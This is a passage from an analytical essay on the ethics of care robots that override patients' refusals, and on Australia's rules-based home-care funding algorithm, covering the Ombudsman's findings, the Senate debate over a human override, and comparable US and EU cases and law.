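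A general dislike of robots making decisions cannot fully explain the Finnish results, because the robot lost no approval when it respected the patient's refusal. But some participants may not have seen leaving a tablet in its packet as a decision. The ten statements do not help much here, because they cover necessity, health, rights and the patient's mental well-being all at once. A low score could mean that force from a robot is more frightening, so it does not establish that such force is a distinct wrong.

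If a care home's residents object only to a machine making the decision, having a nurse approve each decision may satisfy them. Her approval won't resolve their objection if they think that forcing the drug on the patient is wrong.

### Asking the public to set the rules

Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems proposed using public opinion to program care robots. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), they argued that patients, families, carers and health professionals should help choose the rules, because discussion of robot ethics had focused on academics, engineers and lawmakers. Their example was Annie, a fictional elderly woman who lives at home with a robot and one day refuses her medicine.

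In a later survey, they asked Americans which of 12 responses the robot might make, and analysed answers from 223 of them. Six of the responses affected Annie's privacy and six her autonomy. The consequence of missing the medicine also varied, across eight non-fatal conditions that ranged from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. More than 75 per cent of participants agreed with one another on about half of the combinations of response and condition. From these, Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules:

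- The robot should always ask again.
- It should never physically restrain Annie, whatever the condition.
- It should not simply do nothing if she would develop acute schizophrenia.
- For the three most severe conditions, it should record her refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts.
- For the four least severe conditions, it should not restrict her autonomy.

The rule against restraint is the most useful, because people agreed on it even when the medical stakes were high. The rule "always ask again" is too simple, since a robot that never stops asking can wear a patient down. People disagreed about minor breaches of privacy when the condition was mild, so the survey does not settle whether Mrs Pryce's robot may tell her daughter about a missed tablet when the infection is not serious.

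Vanderelst and Willems had wanted to involve patients and carers, but the participants had a median age of 34 and hardly any of them worked in health care.

In another poll, opinion varied with who owned the robot. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, collected 325 responses about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. According to Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), more than three-quarters of respondents thought that a robot Emma owned should bring her alcohol at least sometimes. Fewer than half thought so if someone else owned the robot. The answers were similar for Jack, who is severely obese, has had a stroke and wants junk food. But when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

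The distinction between owned and borrowed robots has some merit, because someone who borrows a hospital's robot may have agreed to the hospital's conditions. But if ownership decided the matter, Emma's say over her own evening would depend on whether she could afford to buy the robot. Mrs Pryce should not lose her right to refuse a tablet because the council paid for her robot. Some respondents had better ideas, such as having the patient and the doctor program the robot together.

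### Who took part and which robot they imagined

Most of these people had never met the robot they were judging, and they may not all have pictured the same one. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz studied a dilemma in which someone can sacrifice one person to save four. People blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. They seemed to be imagining a mechanical robot. In Arriaga's study, by contrast, half of the participants who read about a robot chose one of the two most humanlike pictures when asked what they had imagined. Those who imagined a more humanlike robot judged its conduct slightly more favourably.

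Opinions may also change with experience. Vanderelst and Willems cite a survey of 27 European countries in which over half of respondents wanted to ban robots from care, but also note that people who have used a care robot are generally positive about it. But those users had mostly met robots that helped them, and they might become less positive if a robot stopped them from leaving.

Few participants depended on care themselves. In Arriaga's sample, 11.5 per cent had ever needed care assistance, while 44 per cent had looked after someone at home. Only the Finnish interviews focused on care-home residents, and none of these studies reports results for people with dementia. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that human care workers usually control residents' medicines, and that there is very little qualitative evidence about what happens when residents refuse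 to take them.

Studies that include people with dementia would need methods other than a ten-item questionnaire. Researchers could have a real robot offer residents a drink and, if they refuse, either accept the refusal or ask again, then watch whether they relax, turn away or push the robot aside. Researchers should not test forced medication this way, so evidence about the most serious cases will probably always come from imagined scenarios.

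### What public attitudes can settle

Vanderelst and Willems hold that the ethical limits on robots, as on people, depend on what their social group finds acceptable. This describes fairly well how many customs arise, but a group can accept something that is wrong, and its members can ask whether it is wrong.

Laakasuo's participants thought less of Lena when the patient died of an unrelated illness, though few of them would defend this as a principle. They also thought less of a robot than of a nurse for doing the same thing. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the second judgement is sound or a distortion like the first.

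The residents' reasons are more helpful because other people can examine them. The objection that nobody can question a robot or get it to check the order with the doctor counts against a robot that acts alone and silently, and also against a human nurse who refuses to discuss the matter. It counts less against a robot that stops and connects the patient to a nurse. The objection that a robot is "cold" is harder to assess, but a care home should take a patient's fear into account because she suffers whether or not it is reasonable.

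Majority approval cannot remove a person's right to refuse. In Arriaga's study, the nurse who told Mrs M. she would have to take the medicine still scored above the midpoint of the scale. Mrs M. has no cognitive problems, and in England her refusal would stand regardless of the nurse's score.

The case for letting public opinion settle a question is stronger when several answers would be fair, such as how many reminders a council's robots give by default. Strong public agreement that robots should not restrain people is also a good reason for caution. If the public is wrong about this, some patients will have to wait for a person to help them. That is usually less harmful than being wrongly restrained by a robot, but not when a patient is about to walk into traffic.

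## An algorithm that sets home care: Australia since November 2025

People in these surveys judged imaginary robots whose decisions did not affect them, whereas older Australians live with care decisions made by software. Since a new programme called Support at Home began on 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much home care each applicant gets nationwide. The assessor who visits the older person cannot change the algorithm's decisions. The software is not a care robot, because it has no body and no direct contact with applicants.

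### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person, usually at home, and works through a long questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The questions cover everyday activities, cognition, social and psychological needs, frailty and medical conditions. Assessors can type the answers into a government portal, enter them in an app that uploads them later, or fill in a paper copy first, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026).

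One algorithm then turns the answers into one of eight funding levels, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. A second official, the assessment delegate, checks the answers against the assessor's notes and issues the decision.

Annual funding ranges from A$10,731 at the lowest level to A$78,106 at the highest, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, which is between one and four hours of help a week at A$100 an hour. Priority also matters, because more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026.

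The department says the tool is not artificial intelligence, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it as a "rules-based algorithm". It does not learn from the people it classifies, so it would fail even Floridi and Sanders's undemanding test for agency. A written rule should also be easier to explain than a learned one. But the moral question is the same for the person waiting at home, because a tool that cannot reason ethically has decided how much care she gets and nobody she meets can change that decision.

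The department based the rule on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, given their answers, and experts can disagree. Hindustan Times describes a better method, which is to assess many people, record what care they receive, and find out which amounts lead to good results for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone did this.

The questionnaire combines 11 established tests, each with its own error rate, and the article argues that these errors compound. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. If one test overstates a man's needs and another understates them, the errors may partly cancel out. But if he is proud and tells the assessor that he manages well, most of the tests will understate his needs, and the errors will not cancel out.

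### The case for one rule

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the system on ABC radio in June 2026. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's transcript, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he says that a person carries out every assessment, a second person checks the data, and a third takes part if the applicant asks for a review. Only the application of the rules is automatic, and he thinks the rules must be the same for everyone, wherever they live and whichever organisation assesses them.

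This is a serious argument. If assessors could set the level themselves, a generous one and a strict one might give different amounts to two people with the same needs. When money is limited, a generous assessment may also make someone else wait longer.

But the algorithm can treat people consistently only if assessors describe them consistently. Rae calls the assessment the "subjective piece" and the rules the "objective piece". If one assessor records that Mrs Pryce can undress herself and another records that she cannot, the software will calculate a different sum of money from each assessment.

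Rae also argues that the new system is faster. Some people waited ten months for an assessment under the old one, and the median wait is now under a month. The Audit Office put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change, though a few very long waits can raise an average without affecting the median. But people still do the interviews, so assessors could probably have visited just as quickly if they had kept the power to override the result.

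The rules plainly failed people with motor neurone disease, an incurable condition that can disable someone within months, so in June 2026 the government announced a temporary priority pathway for them. Rae called this continuous improvement, and the opposition called it an admission that the tool was failing. The change helps people who share a named diagnosis with a campaign behind it, but not someone with three moderate illnesses that make each other worse.

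### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal departments, decided to examine the tool. In April 2026 the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported his decision and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Anderson published his report on 26 October.

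According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and he called it a "technological black box". The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had wrongly calculated people's welfare debts. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, let people challenge them, and publish the algorithms and the rules they apply. The other was to put a body in charge of checking such decisions.

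UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a story in The Guardian, adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required. This weakens the government's defence more than the missing override does. If assessors are supposed to guarantee that the algorithm gets good information, the department needs to know that they are qualified.

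Anderson and the department disagreed about testing. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report 2023* (2024) supports him on the trial, since it describes a prototype tested to collect data for a future classification system. A trial can show that a questionnaire is workable without showing the effects of making its result final. According to the Aged Care Guide, officials also told senators that they had never trialled the algorithm before it was introduced.

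The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson still describes many of the outcomes as inappropriate. Complaints are enough to justify "many", but not to work out whether the tool errs in 1 per cent of cases or 20. The industry body Ageing Australia has collected over 150 examples of incorrect results, which do not give an error rate either. It represents care providers, who receive more money when clients have higher funding levels.

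He concluded that a reasonable person would not be confident that the system was fair and consistent. This criticism of the administration does not depend on an error rate, because a department that requires its assessors to accept a result should be able to show why they ought to trust it.

He made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the legislation on needs assessments and the rules behind the algorithm. The department only "noted" the recommendation on substitution and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

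It had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed the information but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Reproducing them would be a good test of transparency, because someone who can reproduce a result can also find out which answer caused it.

### How many people ask for a review

In June, Rae said that about 0.5 per cent of assessments went to review. There were more than 130,000 assessments in the quarter to March 2026, so this would be around 650 requests. When the Aged Care Guide reported the outcomes, reviewers had confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

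Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. That rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people are more likely to complain about a bad result. The low rate of requests also doesn't show that nearly everyone got the right level. Hindustan Times reports that applicants often do not know how the scoring led to their level, and that appealing can be cumbersome and stressful. People who need home care also often lack energy or help.

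A review procedure that depends on complaints can correct every error brought to it and still leave most errors in place. Suppose that 5 per cent of results were wrong. In a quarter with 130,000 assessments, that would be 6,500 errors. If 650 people asked for a review and all of them had wrong results, 5,850 errors would remain.

The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret. Some applicants may have got a new assessment, which would make a review unnecessary, while others may have given up or died. The department could find out by asking the applicants or their families.

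Reviews may also be better at correcting false answers than at correcting a bad rule. If an assessor wrongly recorded that a man could climb stairs, changing the answer may change his level. But if his answers are accurate and the algorithm gives too little weight to falls, a reviewer who must apply the same rule will get the same result.

### Parliament and the missing override

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, senators learned at a hearing that the government had decided in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Senator David Pocock asked officials there what the assessors were for if they could not change the result and their written observations did not count towards it.

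Pocock then sponsored a bill with the Greens and the conservative Coalition to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors overturn a result if the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. It passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026).

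The Labor government opposed the bill. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised a mechanism of his own instead. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a campaigner accuses the government of blocking the bill in the House of Representatives, which would have to pass it for it to become law.

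In November a Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. It urged the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the two algorithms' results, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story. The senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate what people need. The committee extended its inquiry until November 2027, and its Labor members held back their comments until the final report.

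The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to be published in the first half of the year. The new route will help some people with unusual needs, but how many depends on what counts as exceptional and on whether an assessor can start the process without a complaint from the older person. Anderson doubted that an earlier version, announced in July, would be enough, because assessors could only refer mistakes to the department, not correct them.

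One weakness of the bill is that its override only raises people's funding or priority, so it would not correct a result that was too generous. If the total budget is fixed, every increase delays help for someone else in the queue, and that person may be worse off than the one whose assessor stepped in. Supporters can reply that money is not the immediate limit. One member of parliament told the House that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and that providers could have served 30,000 more people. Rae blames the underspending on providers' lack of capacity. If he is right, some people given a higher level of funding will not find a provider to deliver the extra care.

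### Delegation to a machine, or officials deciding by rule

Formally, people make these decisions. According to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a delegate approves access to care under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and sets the funding level under section 78. The delegate must use the method prescribed in the rules, and the algorithm carries out that method.

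Lawmakers have found this arrangement hard to follow. In March 2026, Scarr observed in *Senate Speech* that a user guide forbids assessors to override the tool, but the rule he examined, 81-10, does not mention overriding. Anderson concluded in October that the law gave assessors no power to override it. Both can be right, because a rule that prescribes a method may exclude any other answer without mentioning overrides. Anderson also found that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them.

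The people who wrote and approved the algorithm's rules, rather than the algorithm itself, decide how much care a person with a given set of answers gets. People chose the questions, decided how many points each answer earns, and set the boundaries between levels, as a parliament does when it fixes a pension age. The delegate's name is on the decision, but the delegate contributes very little to the result and has nothing left to decide if the answers match the notes.

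So the system is closer to officials deciding by rule. Letting a procedure settle a moral question in advance is acceptable only if the rule-makers have foreseen the cases, someone records the facts reliably, and the rule-makers can defend the result to the people who lose by it. The tool did badly on the first condition in cases of motor neurone disease. For the second, the department relies on assessors whose qualifications it has not fully checked. The department could hardly meet the third while the rules were unpublished, but it has been better placed to do so since October.

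*First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, an analysis published by Healthed, raises the related complaint that diffuse responsibility makes it hard to tell who decided. An applicant may hear from the assessor that the computer set the level, from the department that the rules require it, and from the minister that the rules must be the same for everyone. All three answers are true, but none explains why she gets two visits a week instead of four.

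The philosophical arguments about machines add little here, because nobody thinks the Integrated Assessment Tool is a moral agent. The assessor is a moral agent, but she has no power to make exceptions based on what she sees. A better algorithm might make exceptions necessary less often, but it would not give her the power to make them.

### Whether a low level can be coercive

Suppose Mrs Pryce lived in Melbourne and the tool gave her too little funding for evening help. Her daughter cannot move in, private carers cost more than she can afford, and the only safe alternative is a care home. Mrs Pryce signs the papers, although she has always said she would stay in her own house. Has anyone coerced her?

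By most accounts of coercion, nobody has coerced her. No official has threatened her or demanded that she move, and nobody set her funding level to get her out of her house. Even under a moral baseline, which compares her situation with what she is owed, coercion requires a proposal that she can accept or refuse, and a letter stating her level is not a proposal. If we called every inadequate service coercive, we would also have no separate word for cases where an official does use someone's funding to force her into a decision.

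In another version of the case, a hospital manager who needs her bed tells her to accept the care home or go home tonight without evening help. This is a coercive threat if the law entitles her to that help and the manager could arrange it. It would also be coercive if the department deliberately set levels low to fill empty places in care homes, but no finding by the Ombudsman or the Senate committee suggests that it did.

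Mrs Pryce has a serious complaint even if nobody has coerced her. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification can be unlawful discrimination. The case concerned two women whose own doctors thought they could live in the community, and the court did not have to decide whether anyone had coerced them. A similar approach suits home care, because it depends on whether the person needs to be in an institution and whether the state could reasonably support her elsewhere. An official could not defend himself by saying that he never made a threat. *Support at Home Program* (2025), from the Senate Community Affairs References Committee, lists the effect on residential care and hospitals among the subjects the committee has to examine.

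### Disputes in the United States

American courts have heard cases about similar algorithms for more than a decade, and have mostly asked whether people received fair notice and a usable explanation.

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion with an algorithm for setting hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid. The algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The lawsuits that followed revealed that the software had mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule because officials had not properly consulted the public before adopting it, and the state later moved to a different assessment. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed recipients to go on suing officials over notices that had not adequately explained the cuts.

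Idaho used a formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal court ordered the state to disclose it, and the plaintiffs discovered that the state had discarded most of the records collected to build the formula because they were incomplete or not credible. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy constitutional due process. The state settled the following year and agreed to develop a new method.

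In both states, people found the errors only because a court case let them examine the algorithm. This is a strong reason to publish such rules before they take effect. The errors also show how an algorithm can apply a mistake to everyone, whereas a careless nurse would have made it only with her own patients.

The private insurer UnitedHealth owns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to end payment too early. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides its staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed.

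UnitedHealth says that nH Predict makes recommendations and people decide. However, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted employees to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program had predicted. An employee with such a target may be allowed to disagree with the program but still lose her job for doing so often.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision about home care surely qualifies as significant. Under guidance that European regulators endorsed in 2018, human involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.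 In Australia, people collect and check the data, but delegates do not have that authority.

The European Court of Justice read the article broadly in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. An agency cannot avoid the article just by having an employee sign the result.

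Article 22 does, however, let a country authorise such systems by law if it provides suitable safeguards. Systems that use health data, as any care assessment must, also require the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The article expressly guarantees human intervention only when a decision rests on a contract or on consent. A European government could therefore probably adopt something like the Australian system, but it would have to justify its safeguards. The United Kingdom loosened its version of the article in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

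The EU's AI Act goes further on overrides. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw these. Developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. Those people need training and authority, and must be made aware that humans tend to rely too much on machines. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

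These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Act may not cover a tool like Australia's. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Whether a scoring formula counts as AI could depend on whether people wrote the scores or a program derived them from data. An older person's right to an override would then depend on that difference, even though both kinds of software could give her the same letter. The GDPR avoids this problem because Article 22 applies to every kind of automated processing.

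### Whether staff would use an override

A legal power to override an automated system has already gone unused in Australia. In 2022 Parliament gave welfare officials more discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments after a missed obligation, but nobody added this step to the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically. The officials did not consider using their discretion either, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, which reports on an earlier investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The mistake went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, and the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. If Parliament restores the override in aged care, the software and the user guide will have to change as well as the Act.

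Staff may also choose not to use an override that works. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The low rate could mean that clerks agreed with the program nearly every time, were too busy to question it, or were afraid of having to justify a change.

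Evidence from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. A program there gives staff a risk score when somebody reports a concern about a child. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the family and evidently used it. An aged care assessor who has spent an hour in someone's home also has other information, so Allegheny may be the closer comparison if her employer gives her time to use that information and does not set a target like the one STAT described.

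The Australian department could measure this directly by having a second assessor visit a random sample of people and choose a level before seeing the algorithm's result. If the two assessors usually agreed with each other and disagreed with the algorithm, the rule would need correcting. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the algorithm, Rae would have a good argument against giving them discretion. The same sample would also show whether assessors use an override in the cases that need it, which a count of overrides cannot show.

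In June the government set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. It would be sensible to spend some of it on a study like this. The second visits should be at a different time of day from the first, because two assessors who both came in the morning would agree about Mrs Pryce without seeing how she is in the evening.
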